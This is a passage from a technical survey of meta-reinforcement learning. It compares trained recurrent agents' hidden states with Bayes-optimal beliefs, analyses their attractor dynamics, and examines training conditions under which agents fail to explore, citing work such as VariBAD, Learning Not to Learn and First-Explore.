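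A machine $M$ simulates a machine $N$ if there is a map $\phi$ from the states of $N$ to the states of $M$ that satisfies two conditions for every input and every state that $N$ can reach:

$$\phi\big(g_N(x,s)\big) = g_M\big(x, \phi(s)\big), \qquad f_N(x,s) = f_M\big(x, \phi(s)\big)$$

The transition condition requires that translating a state and then updating it gives the same result as updating it and then translating it. The output condition requires that $M$ produces the same output from the translated state as $N$ does from the original. If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

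Trained networks never meet these conditions exactly, so Mikulik and colleagues measured how far they were from doing so:

1. They gave both agents the same inputs. On bandits, the trained network played, and the Bayesian agent received the same actions and rewards.
2. They reduced the network's state, which had 64 numbers for prediction tasks and 512 for bandits, to its main directions of variation. They kept as many directions as the Bayesian agent has numbers in its memory, between two and four.
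3. They trained a small network to serve as $\phi$ on 500 lifetimes and tested it on 500 others.
4. The state dissimilarity $D_s$ is the mean squared error between the translated states and the states that the other agent actually had.
5. For the output dissimilarity $D_o$, they put the translated state into the other agent and compared the resulting output with the original one. On prediction tasks they compared probabilities, and on bandits they compared reward.

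They then repeated the last three steps in the opposite direction. "RNN → Opt" maps the network's states to the Bayes-optimal agent's states, and low dissimilarities mean that the Bayes-optimal agent simulates the network. "Opt → RNN" maps the states the other way, so low dissimilarities there mean that the network simulates the Bayes-optimal agent.

Ordinary decoding measures only one of these four numbers, the state dissimilarity for RNN → Opt. The coin example shows what the other three add. Suppose a trained network ends up in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, as the toy unit does, and correctly predicts 3/5 from each. The network is optimal, and mapping its states to the Bayesian's is easy because both states map to "2 heads, 1 tail".

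In the opposite direction, each Bayesian state has to map to a single network state, even though the network could be in any of several. With the toy unit's values, the guess with the smallest squared error is the average of 0.75, 1.25 and −0.25, which is about 0.58. No sequence of three tosses produces this value, so the state dissimilarity cannot reach zero. The output may also be wrong, because the network was never trained to predict from that state.

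### Near-identical behavior, equivalence in one direction

Mikulik and colleagues applied the test to 14 tasks with known solutions. In ten of them, the network predicts the next item in a sequence, such as a coin toss or a draw from a bell curve with an unknown mean. The other four are two-armed bandits. Every lifetime lasts 20 steps. The researchers trained ten LSTM networks on each task from different starting weights.

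The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents, and some example runs stayed close even when the researchers extended the lifetime to 30 steps. The match is more impressive on prediction tasks, where the comparison covers every probability the network outputs. On bandit tasks, the comparison covers only reward, and the reference agent chose arms by the Gittins index, which is not exactly optimal over a fixed 20 pulls.

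The ten networks behaved differently from one another early in training and then converged on Bayes-optimal behavior. This supports the theoretical claim that training on return leads to the Bayes-optimal policy, at least on tasks this small.

The structural results differed between the two directions. For RNN → Opt, the output dissimilarity was low on both kinds of task and the state dissimilarity was low almost everywhere, so the Bayes-optimal agent simulates the trained network very well. For Opt → RNN, the output dissimilarity was often too large to neglect, so the network does not always simulate the Bayes-optimal agent accurately. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks hold several states where the Bayes-optimal agent needs one, as in the coin example.

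That explanation is plausible, but their procedure allows another. To put a Bayesian state into the network, they used the map to set the two to four main directions of the network's state and fixed the others at their average. The main directions account for 88% to 97% of the variation in a trained network's state. If the network's output depends on some of the remaining variation, removing it could distort the output even in a network without duplicate states.

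On bandits, training often did not lower the state dissimilarity, which Mikulik and colleagues attribute to the same reservoir effect that complicates decoding. Even in the untrained networks, a few directions captured at least 90% of the variation, so low-dimensional activity is not evidence of learning either. The output comparison for RNN → Opt is better evidence because it requires the translated states to lead to the same decisions.

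### VariBAD, an agent with an explicit belief

If training on reward does not lead a network to merge redundant states, a designer can add a training objective that does. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD* (variational Bayes-Adaptive Deep RL), had already built an agent that maintains an explicit approximate belief.

A recurrent network, the encoder, reads the history $\tau_{:t}$ and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution $q(m \mid \tau_{:t})$. The variable $m$ is a short vector that stands for the task, and the network learns what its components mean. A second network, the decoder, takes a sample of $m$ and tries to predict the states and rewards of the whole lifetime, including steps that the encoder has not seen yet. The policy receives the current state together with the mean and variance. At each step $t$, training raises the quantity

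$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau_{:H^+} \mid m)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(m \mid \tau_{:t})\,\big\|\,q(m \mid \tau_{:t-1})\big)$$

where $H^+$ is the length of the lifetime. The left-hand term is high when $m$ allows good predictions. The right-hand term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the previous one, so the belief should change only as much as the new evidence justifies.

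Predicting the future pushes $q$ towards a real belief about the task. Early in a lifetime, the history is compatible with many tasks, and the decoder does best on average if its predictions reflect how likely each task is. A network trained to predict coin tosses learns Bayesian probabilities for the same reason.

According to Zintgraf and colleagues, removing the decoder and this objective turns VariBAD into RL². The policy has no memory, so all inner learning happens through changes in the distribution over $m$, as Hoppmann and Scholz note. In most experiments, the encoder learned only from prediction and received no reward-based training signal.

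Zintgraf and colleagues tested variBAD on a 5 × 5 grid with a goal in an unknown cell. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically in its first episode and goes straight to the goal in the second. An agent that repeatedly picks one possible goal at random and walks there, as in Thompson sampling, needed six episodes to match an agent that knows the goal, while variBAD needed three. In a hand-picked example, variBAD's decoder assigned no chance of reward to cells the agent had visited and a nonzero chance to the rest. Once the agent found the goal, the variance of $m$ fell almost to zero.

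Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode when simulated robots had to run in an unknown direction, at an unknown speed, or with unfamiliar bodies. RL² got less reward than VariBAD on one of the four tasks, and its training was slower and less stable. VariBAD's explicit belief therefore improved reward somewhat, but RL² often performed well without one.

*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) builds the same idea into a newer recurrent architecture. Instead of an unlabelled hidden state, its policy takes two vectors as input, one for the agent's belief and one for its uncertainty. Labelling the vectors this way does not make them a correct posterior, so they also need to be compared with the exact belief.

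### Adding prediction to an otherwise identical agent

Kuo, Hou and colleagues compared agents' hidden states with the exact Bayesian belief in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. They tested RL² against a predictive agent much like VariBAD. Unlike VariBAD, this agent predicts only the next observation and reward, and it allows the hidden facts to change during a lifetime.

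Both agents have a recurrent layer of 256 units, followed by a narrow layer of 4 to 16 units (the bottleneck) and a small network that chooses actions. In RL², reward trains all three parts. In the predictive agent, prediction trains the recurrent layer and the bottleneck, and reward trains only the part that chooses actions. The bottleneck is the same size in both agents, so it cannot by itself explain any difference between them.

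The tasks fall into six classes:

- a two-armed bandit with fixed payout probabilities and 40 pulls
- two-armed bandits whose arms switch between better and worse payouts
- the tiger task, in which one door hides a tiger (−100) and the other a treasure (+10), and the agent can pay 1 to listen for the tiger, hearing the correct side 70% or 80% of the time
- a tiger task in which the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step
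- the oracle bandit, a variant of the eleven-arm bandit of Wang and colleagues
- a cart on a line that has to find out from noisy rewards which end is its goal

Counting each setting as a separate task, the predictive agent came close to the Bayes-optimal return on all ten tasks, and RL² did so on eight. RL² failed on the oracle bandit and on the hardest tiger task, where the tiger moves and listening gives its correct location only 70% of the time.

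Kuo and colleagues then ran state-machine simulation on both the recurrent layer and the bottleneck. They made the test somewhat stricter than the original by using histories from the Bayes-optimal agent. The table gives the average state dissimilarity, in hundredths, for the mapping from the Bayes-optimal agent to the network, which is the direction that detects redundant states.

| Task | Bottleneck, RL² | Bottleneck, predictive | Recurrent layer, RL² | Recurrent layer, predictive |
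|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.4 | 0.8 | 11.4 | 21.4 |
| Switching bandit, identical arms | 2.4 | 1.1 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Fixed tiger, 80% accuracy | 8.0 | 2.9 | 25.0 | 28.3 |
| Moving tiger, 70% accuracy | 7.1 | 2.3 | 35.4 | 20.7 |
| Oracle bandit | 51.3 | 2.3 | 53.7 | 39.3 |
| Cart | 30.5 | 13.2 | 36.0 | 32.8 |

In the bottleneck, the predictive agent is closer than RL² to the minimal belief on every task, including those where the two agents earn the same reward. On the switching bandits, both agents have about equally low output dissimilarity, so RL²'s redundant states do no harm there.

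The recurrent layers, by contrast, are far from the minimal belief in both agents, and on the two-armed bandit the predictive agent's layer is further away than RL²'s. The recurrent layer is the actual hidden state, the memory that the network carries from one step to the next, so even the predictive agent keeps a redundant record and computes a compact belief from it at each step. The size of these errors depends on how strongly a layer's activity varies, so small differences between columns mean little.

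Comparing in only one direction can mislead, because a layer whose activity never changed would be perfectly predictable from the belief but contain no information. Something like this happened on the oracle bandit when Kuo and colleagues removed the KL term from the predictive agent. The state dissimilarity from the Bayes-optimal agent to the bottleneck stayed low, at 0.026, but in the other direction it was 0.244 because the bottleneck had lost much of the information about the good arm.

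### Why RL² failed on the oracle bandit

The oracle bandit has the same payoffs as the 2016 task but lasts six pulls. RL² pulled the eleventh arm to get its information but did not reliably use it, whereas Wang and colleagues' agent had done both.

The most obvious difference is how the reward was encoded. The 2016 agent had a separate input unit for each possible payment (a one-hot encoding), while Kuo and colleagues gave their network the reward as a single number. Their network therefore had to divide the range from 0.1 to 1 into ten intervals and assign an arm to each, which is harder to learn from reward alone.

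The two papers differ in more than the encoding. The 2016 agent used an LSTM and received the current time step as an input, while Kuo and colleagues used a plain recurrent network without gates and did not give it the time step. The lifetimes and discount factors also differed, so comparing the papers doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding. The comparison does show that RL²'s failure depends on the details of the setup and is not a general inability to give up immediate reward for information and then use that information.

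The simulation results suggest that RL²'s recurrent layer usually contained the identity of the good arm, but that much of this information did not reach the part of the network that chooses actions. A decoder could read the belief from the recurrent layer with an average error of 0.005, not much worse than the 0.001 for the predictive agent. From RL²'s bottleneck, the average error was 0.065. The errors varied widely between runs. Successfully decoding the belief from the recurrent layer would not have revealed that the agent was playing badly.

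Kuo and colleagues attribute the poor policy to the poor representation. But the poor policy could also cause the poor representation, since a network that never learns to use the oracle's answer gets no extra reward for representing it clearly. Prediction trains the predictive agent's memory whether or not its policy is good yet, and on this task that was enough to make the policy succeed.

### Transfer and ablations

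A compact belief might also help an agent on tasks it has not trained on. Kuo and colleagues tested agents trained on the moving tiger task with 70% listening accuracy on a version with 80% accuracy, without further training. The predictive agent's return was −15.94, close to the optimum, and RL²'s was −25.56.

This is weaker evidence about transfer than it looks, because RL² had failed to master the 70% version in training, and its low score at 80% may simply carry over that failure. The absolute scores also make it unclear how much the agents used their beliefs. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.95, an agent that listens at all 30 steps and never opens a door scores −15.7. The predictive agent's score is consistent with a mostly cautious policy.

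In another test, agents trained on oracle bandits whose good arm was always among the first five, then continued training with it among the other five. The predictive agent learned the new version much faster than RL². Here too, RL² had trouble with the original task, so a cleaner test would use a task that both agents have mastered.

The ablations, which removed or changed one component at a time, are better evidence of what produces the compact belief. Without the KL term, the bottleneck matched the Bayes-optimal states less closely on most tasks, and much less closely on the oracle bandit. The switching bandit was an exception, where the match improved slightly in one direction. Training the recurrent layer on reward as well as prediction generally did not improve the match. Prediction therefore seems to provide most of the benefit, with the KL term as a useful constraint.

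On the oracle bandit, performance and the match with the belief both broke down when the bottleneck had a width of one or two, but larger widths, up to 32, worked about equally well. The predictive agent evidently did not need a tight bottleneck to form a compact belief.

### Beyond tasks with exact solutions

All these comparisons require a known exact belief. For state-machine simulation, the researcher must also know the best action for every belief. This limits the evidence to tasks with a few hidden quantities, which are unusually well suited to compact memories. When the order of events matters, the ideal memory may be so large that a network has to leave some of it out.

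The small tasks also require little memory. A network with 512 numbers in its state can store 20 pulls redundantly. Longer lifetimes would leave less room for redundancy, but the network would not necessarily move closer to the full belief as a result. The two-unit networks of Hennig and colleagues kept only what they needed to predict reward, and the agents of Lambrechts and colleagues discarded information about variables that never affected reward. A large agent with too little spare memory might do the same and become less like a complete Bayesian observer while earning just as much reward.

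When states are continuous, sample-based approximations like the one on the mountainside can replace exact beliefs. Mikulik and colleagues note that researchers can also use simulation to compare two trained networks, without any Bayes-optimal agent. They think the main difficulty is generating enough test histories to cover what a complex agent might experience. A map fitted to too few histories could look accurate but fail in situations those histories didn't include.

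*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) has agents write their belief as a line of text at each step, so no decoding is needed. A simulator computes the exact posterior and checks the line against it. If the evidence leaves cups 2 and 4 as possible hiding places, then "cups 2, 4" is exact, "cup 4" is too narrow and "all" is too wide. The agent does not keep its earlier reasoning, so this line carries its belief from one turn to the next. The simulator still has to list every possible hidden answer, and checking the text does not show what the network's internal activity contains. As the paper's title indicates, an agent can also state one belief and answer according to another.

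## How the hidden state moves while the agent adapts

The agent's inner learning is the movement of its hidden state from one step to the next. Decoding shows what the hidden state contains after a given history, but not how it moves. With frozen weights, a recurrent network updates its hidden state by the same rule at every step, which makes it a dynamical system. Tools for analyzing such systems can show where the hidden state ends up under a given input and how fast the effects of old inputs fade.

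### Points, lines and cycles

A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. For example, a single unit that follows $h \leftarrow \tanh(2h + x)$ has fixed points at 0 and about ±0.96 when its input $x$ is 0. The outer two are attractors because nearby states move towards them, while any small deviation from 0 grows.

This unit can store one bit, such as which of two arms is better. If its state is 0.96, a single input of −1 lowers it to 0.72, and it soon returns to 0.96. An input of −3 instead lowers it to −0.80, and it then settles at −0.96. In the two-armed bandits of *Learning Not to Learn* (2020), the hidden state of agents that learned went to one of two fixed points, depending on which arm was better, while agents that did not learn had a single attractor.

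The set of starting states that lead to an attractor is its basin. For example, Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) describe a hand-built network that plans routes in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*. The network normally settles on the shorter of two paths to a goal, but it settles on the longer one if its activity starts close to the pattern for that path.

A unit can store a running count of successes minus failures by following $h \leftarrow h + x$, where $x$ is 1 after a success and −1 after a failure. Without input, every value of $h$ is a fixed point, so the unit keeps its current count. In a larger network, a line of fixed points is a line attractor if nearby states move back onto it. Storing two independent counts requires a plane of fixed points.

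Trained networks usually only approximate this. Without input, a unit that follows $h \leftarrow 0.99h + x$ has one fixed point, at 0, but it still holds 82% of its count after 20 steps. Researchers call such nearly stationary states slow points. They are good enough for a lifetime of 20 pulls, but not for one of 500.

A limit cycle is a closed loop of states that attracts nearby states. If the inputs to $h \leftarrow 0.5h + x$ alternate between 1 and 0, $h$ ends up alternating between 4/3 and 2/3 wherever it starts, because each step halves the distance between any two runs that started at different values. The cycle is a property of the unit and the source of its inputs together.

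### Agents that have settled into a routine

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* reports cycles of this kind in a wide range of agents trained in the style of RL². Some agents explored random 10 × 10 mazes, seeing only the 3 × 3 cells around them. Others played games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels. Each agent used a plain recurrent network, a GRU or Mamba, a newer recurrent design. The agents were trained with either PPO, a standard gradient-based algorithm, or evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favor those that score well.

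After a few episodes in the same maze or level, an agent repeated one route, and its hidden state traced a closed loop. Measured across all its dimensions, the state returned to within about 0.00001 of where the loop began, so the loop was not an artefact of plotting the state in two dimensions.

To measure stability, the researchers ran two copies of an agent, one with a tiny disturbance, and tracked the distance $\delta_t$ between them. They averaged $\log(\delta_{t+1}/\delta_t)$ over 1,000 steps. An average of −0.01 would mean the gap shrinks by about 1% per step. The values were mostly negative for trained agents and positive for networks with random weights, in which small differences grew.

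The researchers also added random noise to the hidden states of settled agents. In most environments, the state soon returned to its loop. Recovery took much longer in the games Bossfight and Bigfish, where moving enemies and fish keep the agent's observations from repeating.

A loop alone is weak evidence of anything sophisticated. An agent that repeats its route keeps getting the same observations, and any network in which differences shrink will settle into a cycle when its inputs repeat, as the halving unit does. The paper proves a general version of this.

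To find out what training adds, the researchers started a network from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed it the same recorded sequence of observations. Many states settled into stable loops, but most of these loops produced the wrong actions, which would have taken the agent off the route in a real maze. Only trained networks had loops that produced the right actions. The same observations can keep a network in different loops depending on where it started, which also shows how such a network can have memory.

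Similar routes produced loops that were close together. The researchers found correlations above 0.7 between the two sets of measurements along all ten dimensions they checked. In a control with random states chosen to produce the same actions, the correlations dropped sharply after three dimensions. But that control drew each state independently of the one before. An untrained recurrent network receiving the same observations would be a stricter test, because similar observations alone might give it similar states.

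These cycles occur in an agent that has finished adapting. The researchers began their analysis once behavior had stabilised, and they don't explain how rewards move the hidden state towards a loop. In the mazes, the learning happened during the roughly 250 steps that agents typically needed to settle on a route.

### Following the learning itself

One way to study the learning is to treat each kind of outcome as a separate update rule and find where the agent would end up if that outcome kept repeating. For the Bayesian learner on the two-step task, repeated rewards in state A raise the belief that A is better towards a fixed point at 0.97. The belief never reaches certainty because the states may swap on any trial.

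Ji-An and colleagues use such fixed points to tell learning rules apart. On a task where the better of two actions occasionally changes, their Bayesian model has two attractors, one at a strong preference for each action. A model-free learner has a third, at indifference, because repeated failures lower the value of one action without raising the value of the other.

*Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference* (Schwarcz, Bauer et al., 2025) tracks the hidden state of networks as they infer two unknowns at once. Each trial starts in an unsafe state, which can turn safe at any step and then stays safe. At every step, the agent receives a "go" or "no-go" signal, which is always "go" in the safe state and is "go" with probability $\theta$ in the unsafe state. Acting ends the trial, but earns a reward only if the state is safe. The agent should therefore wait for a run of go signals,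 and wait longer when $\theta$ is high. However, it observes neither the state nor $\theta$, and $\theta$ changes between blocks of trials without warning.

The same signal can be evidence for a higher or a lower $\theta$, depending on the signals before it. Suppose $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and the unsafe state turns safe with probability 0.1 per step. A no-go signal at the start lowers the probability that $\theta = 0.7$ from 0.50 to 0.30. After three go signals, that probability is 0.75, and a no-go signal then raises it to 0.84. The three go signals might have been genuine, but the no-go signal shows that the state was still unsafe, so all three were false. An agent that estimated $\theta$ from a running average of the signals would lower its estimate instead.

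Schwarcz and colleagues trained ten LSTM networks with actor-critic from reward alone. The networks earned nearly as much reward as the Bayes-optimal agent and adjusted their waiting times within the first trial after $\theta$ changed, before any reward could reflect the change. Two directions in the hidden activity account for much of this behavior. One varied with how close the Bayesian agent would be to acting, and the other with $\theta$.

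During a run of go signals, the hidden state's value along the second direction barely changed after a brief initial shift. It rose when a no-go signal ended the run, as in the worked example. A signal's effect on the network's estimate of $\theta$ thus depends on what came before. The no-go signal also reset the network's tendency to act to a level that depended on $\theta$. The networks took a few steps to make this reset, which the Bayesian agent makes in one.

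An exact Bayesian observer keeps a probability for every combination of state and $\theta$. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that their networks instead learned an approximation that keeps the main features of Bayesian updating. There is good evidence for those features but weaker evidence that the full distribution is missing, because three directions account for 88% of the variance in the networks' activity and the remaining 12% could carry more of the distribution.

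These experiments also address the objection that untrained networks already contain decodable beliefs. Schwarcz and colleagues froze random recurrent and input weights and trained only the output. A decoder could read the state and $\theta$ from these networks almost as well as from fully trained ones, but the partly trained networks earned far less reward and waited less when $\theta$ was high, when they should have waited longer. Their memory of earlier signals faded after several go signals in a row, which is when the agent has to decide, and the decoder's good average accuracy hid this failure.

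Supplying $\theta$ as an input made the average waiting times rise with $\theta$, but individual waits still varied too much. These networks therefore needed trained recurrent connections even when they did not have to infer $\theta$. A more carefully scaled random network might do better, as the ones that Hennig and colleagues used to predict reward did. However, timing a single action requires more precision than predicting an average.

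### Different objectives, different attractors

The training objective can determine which kind of attractor a network develops. In *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors*, Xu and Barak (2020) moved a simulated agent at random around a square arena where it could sense only the neighboring cells. They trained some networks to output the agent's position and others to output the last wall it had touched, and left a third group untrained. They then froze the recurrent weights and trained only the output to reach a reward.

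Xu and Barak looked for slow points by recording hidden states during movement and letting each one drift for a limited number of steps under a neutral input. The position networks had smooth sheets of slow points, roughly one sheet for each wall, on which nearby positions lay next to each other. The wall networks had four separate points, one per wall. The untrained networks had no clear slow points.

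These structures affected what the agents could learn next. The position networks did better when obstacles blocked the usual route, because the agent could find a new way to a known place. The wall networks did better when the experimenters stretched the arena, which changes distances but not the order of landmarks. A system that combined the two kinds of network handled both changes better than any single network.

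This experiment shows that a network's memory can suit some later tasks better than others, even in the same arena. It is not recurrent meta-reinforcement learning in the full sense, because reward never shaped the recurrent weights and the hidden state started at random on every trial.

### Observing and intervening

A variable can follow the belief closely without affecting what the agent does, as RL²'s failure on the oracle bandit illustrates. To show that a variable affects choices, researchers have to change it in a running agent and see whether the choices change.

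Most of the work above does not do this. Schwarcz and colleagues gave different agents the same sequences of signals and compared trained with untrained weights, but did not alter the hidden state. Xu and Barak let hidden states drift only to locate slow points, and Ji-An and colleagues analysed their agents' choices and states.

The study of limit cycles did intervene on the hidden state, and did more than add noise. The researchers took the hidden state of a GRU agent that had settled on a route through a maze and gave it to an agent at the start of an episode. That agent then settled in about 50 steps instead of 250. The advantage remained when they kept only the directions most related to the route and randomised the rest, and it disappeared when they randomised only those directions. The agent therefore uses the information in these directions. But that information describes a finished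 route, while a belief held during a search would also have to represent uncertainty.

Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025), in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, intervened on network activity that is closer to a belief. In their task, one option is rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these probabilities swap once at an unknown point. They found a direction in the networks' activity that tracks the probability that the swap has happened. Pushing the activity along this direction made the networks change their choice earlier, and pushing it the opposite way delayed the change. Both effects were significantly stronger than those of a push in a random direction.

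However, Kim and colleagues had trained these networks to imitate choices based on a Bayesian model's estimate of when the swap occurred. Their result shows that a network can use such a variable, but not that training on reward alone would produce one. Mikulik and colleagues inserted states into bandit agents trained on reward in their simulation test, but they overwrote the whole hidden state, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the belief.

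A more decisive experiment could use a reward-trained agent on the two-step task. The experimenter would record one hidden state while the agent is undecided and another while it is nearly sure that B is better, then copy only the part that encodes this belief from the second state into the first. The agent should then choose as if it favored B. Copying a simple preference for action 2 would have the same effect, so the experimenter would also have to test how the agent learns afterwards.

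If the copied part is a belief, a surprising reward in A should now change it less than it would in an undecided agent. If it is a learned value, the change should be larger. In the control conditions, random changes of the same size should not produce this pattern, and copying between two histories that lead to the same belief should change nothing. A negative result would need careful interpretation, because the network could undo the change before the next choice.

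## Training conditions under which agents fail to learn or explore

Most of the agents whose hidden states researchers have analysed learned to adapt, but the same training procedure can also produce an agent that behaves the same way on every task, whatever rewards it receives. This fixed behaviour is sometimes the best possible policy, but training can also miss a better one. The two cases can look identical, so telling them apart requires working out how much reward exploration could have earned.

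### When a fixed habit is the best policy

Lange and Sprekeler, in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied a bandit with two arms. One arm always pays 0. The other pays a noisy amount $r$ whose average $\mu$ differs from task to task and is usually negative:

$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}(-1, \sigma_p^2), \qquad r \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma_l^2)$$

Here $\sigma_p$ measures how much the tasks differ, and $\sigma_l$ how noisy a single pull is. The noise determines how many pulls an agent needs to estimate $\mu$. Their theory considers an agent that pulls the noisy arm $n$ times, forms a Bayesian estimate $\hat\mu$, and then keeps to the better-looking arm for the rest of its $T$ pulls. Its expected return is

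$$-n + (T-n)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mu \cdot \mathbf{1}(\hat\mu > 0)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\hat\mu > 0)$ is 1 if the estimate is positive and 0 otherwise. Each exploratory pull costs 1 on average, and the benefit comes from the tasks on which the agent ends up choosing the noisy arm. The table gives the expected return for $T = 100$ and $\sigma_p = 1$, where the noisy arm is the better one on 16% of tasks.

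| Exploratory pulls | $\sigma_l = 1$ | $\sigma_l = 1.5$ | $\sigma_l = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.49 | −0.22 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 2.27 | 0.17 | −1.04 |
| 3 | 2.17 | 0.18 | −1.25 |
| 4 | 1.68 | −0.11 | −1.59 |

As the noise grows, the best number of exploratory pulls drops from two or three straight to none, so the theory predicts a sharp boundary between exploring and not exploring. A longer lifetime moves this boundary towards higher noise, because the agent has more time to benefit from what it learns.

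Exploration can also fail to raise expected reward because the tasks are too similar. With $\sigma_p = 0.5$, the noisy arm is better on only 2.3% of tasks. Even if a single pull revealed $\mu$ exactly, exploring would lower total reward over 100 pulls by 0.58 on average. It would raise expected reward only in lifetimes longer than about 237 pulls.

Lange and Sprekeler trained about 400 RL²-style LSTM agents across a grid of values for $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$, and counted how often each agent pulled the noisy arm on machines where that arm averaged −1. The agents fell into the two predicted regimes, and the boundary between them moved with the lifetime as the theory predicts. Agents with two attractors in their hidden state explored by trying the noisy arm first. Those with a single attractor chose the zero arm from the start, even on machines where the noisy arm was better.

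An agent of the second kind has not necessarily failed. If exploring lowers the average return over the task distribution, the Bayes-optimal policy is to ignore the noisy arm, even on the 16% of tasks where this turns out to be a mistake.

The formula places the boundary slightly too early because it fixes $n$ in advance. With $\sigma_l = 2$, every entry in the table is a loss, but an agent can earn about 0.9 per lifetime if it pulls the noisy arm once and pulls it five more times only when the first reward exceeds 0.4. Agents that stopped exploring exactly at the formula's boundary would therefore have missed some reward near it. Well beyond the boundary, the fixed habit is optimal.

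### The same habit as a training failure

In the middle column of the table, two or three exploratory pulls earn more than none, but one pull earns less. This can hinder training, because an agent that never explores is at a local maximum, where a small step towards exploration lowers its return.

To look for this effect, Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different starting weights on one setting close to the boundary, on the side where exploring was the better strategy. Some networks explored, and others never pulled the noisy arm. Those that never did had failed, although they behaved the same as optimal agents on the other side of the boundary. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted similar strategies.

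The training schedule may have contributed to the split. The discount factor started at 0.4 and rose to 0.999, so early in training a reward ten pulls in the future counted for about a ten-thousandth of its value. At that stage, only a temporary bonus for random choices favoured exploration. The experiment does not separate the effect of this schedule from that of the two peaks.

In a second experiment, agents trained on longer lifetimes relied less on habit and more on learning. The agents moved through a 6 × 6 grid with a small reward in a fixed place, a medium reward in one of five possible places and a large reward in one of eleven. Agents trained on short lifetimes always walked to the small reward. Those trained on longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those trained on the longest searched for the large one. The agents' hidden activity also spread over more dimensions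 as their behaviour became more adaptive.

### The exploration trap

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, describe a more severe version of this failure, which longer training does not cure. Their simplest example is a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always pays 0.5. The averages of the other nine come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the best of them pays about 1.49 on average. A good player should test the nine arms and then stay with the best. Training removes this behaviour before the agent can master it:

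1. At the start, the network has random weights and cannot reliably return to a good arm it has found.
2. Trying the nine uncertain arms therefore earns about 0 per pull, while the first arm earns 0.5.
3. Outer learning reinforces the choice that earned more, so the agent explores less and less.
4. Without exploration, the agent rarely finds a better arm, so training has few chances to teach it to return to one.

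An agent that returns to the best of the nine arms on a fraction $q$ of its pulls, and otherwise picks among the nine at random, earns about $1.49q$ per pull. This exceeds the first arm's 0.5 only when $q$ is above a third. Below that level, training pushes the agent to give up on the nine arms and pull the first. If the first arm gave 0 instead, any $q$ above zero would earn more than that arm.

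In Norman and Clune's comparison, when the first arm gave a reward of 0.5, four of five RL² runs learned to pull only that arm and scored exactly 50. The average over all five runs was 56.1. When the first arm gave 0, RL² averaged 117.9, even though less reward was available. The agents could evidently learn to remember and return to good arms, so the failure came from the rewards during training.

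They found the same pattern in "dark treasure rooms", 9 × 9 grids in which an agent searches for objects it cannot see over ten episodes. In the hard version, the objects' values range uniformly from −4 to 2, so a first visit costs 1 on average. One object in three has a positive value, averaging 1. Visiting an unknown object and returning $n$ times if it is good therefore yields

$$-1 + \tfrac{n}{3}$$

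which is positive only for more than three returns. In the easy version, values range from 0 to 2 and exploring pays immediately.

The table also includes variBAD, the agent with an explicit belief, and HyperX, a later method that adds a temporary bonus for visiting new states.

| Total reward | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, first arm pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – |
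| Bandit, first arm pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | – | – |
| Treasure rooms, hard | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Treasure rooms, easy | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Maze with visible goals of unknown value | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

In the maze, where a perfect agent could earn at most 0.64, both RL² and variBAD learned to spin on the spot and avoid every goal, even though variBAD maintains an explicit belief about the task.

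### Training exploration and exploitation separately

First-Explore avoids the trap by training two policies. The exploiting policy receives the record of earlier exploration and plays one episode for as much reward as possible. The exploring policy is scored only on how well the exploiting policy does afterwards, so it is not penalized for losing reward while it explores. The policies learn by imitating exploiting episodes that match or beat the best return so far, and exploring episodes that lead to a new best. After training, Norman and Clune try different numbers of exploring episodes before the switch to exploitation, and keep the number that yields the most reward.

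First-Explore differs from RL² not only in its objective but also in using a transformer and a different outer algorithm. It outperforms RL² even on the easy versions, so part of its advantage is unrelated to the trap. The drop in RL²'s own performance from the easy to the hard versions is better evidence for the trap.

One drawback of separating the policies is that the exploring policy prepares only for the next exploiting episode, so it may miss a search that takes several episodes to become useful. It also doesn't account for harm it causes while exploring. Norman and Clune give the example of a cooking robot whose experiments endanger people in the kitchen. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) offers a less drastic remedy as an option, which is to keep a single policy but set the reward for designated exploration episodes to zero during training.

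An agent can learn to explore even when exploring reduces its immediate reward. The eleven-arm bandit network of 2016 learned to pull a poor arm for its information. Pulling that arm first beats random guessing if the agent uses the information on just 6% of its remaining pulls, so exploring is worthwhile even with a very unreliable memory. RL² later failed on the oracle bandit for a different reason, as it gave up reward to get the information but then did not use it consistently.

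### Removing structure, memory and long-term credit

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts propose three conditions under which an agent trained only to maximise reward will explore. The task must last long enough for early information to remain useful, the agent must remember what happened, and training must credit an action with rewards in later episodes. They test each condition by removing it.

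The agent is a pretrained language model with three billion parameters, then trained to predict the return of each action. In the tables, 0 is the reward from random play and 1 is the reward of an agent that knows the task. Each bandit episode is one pull.

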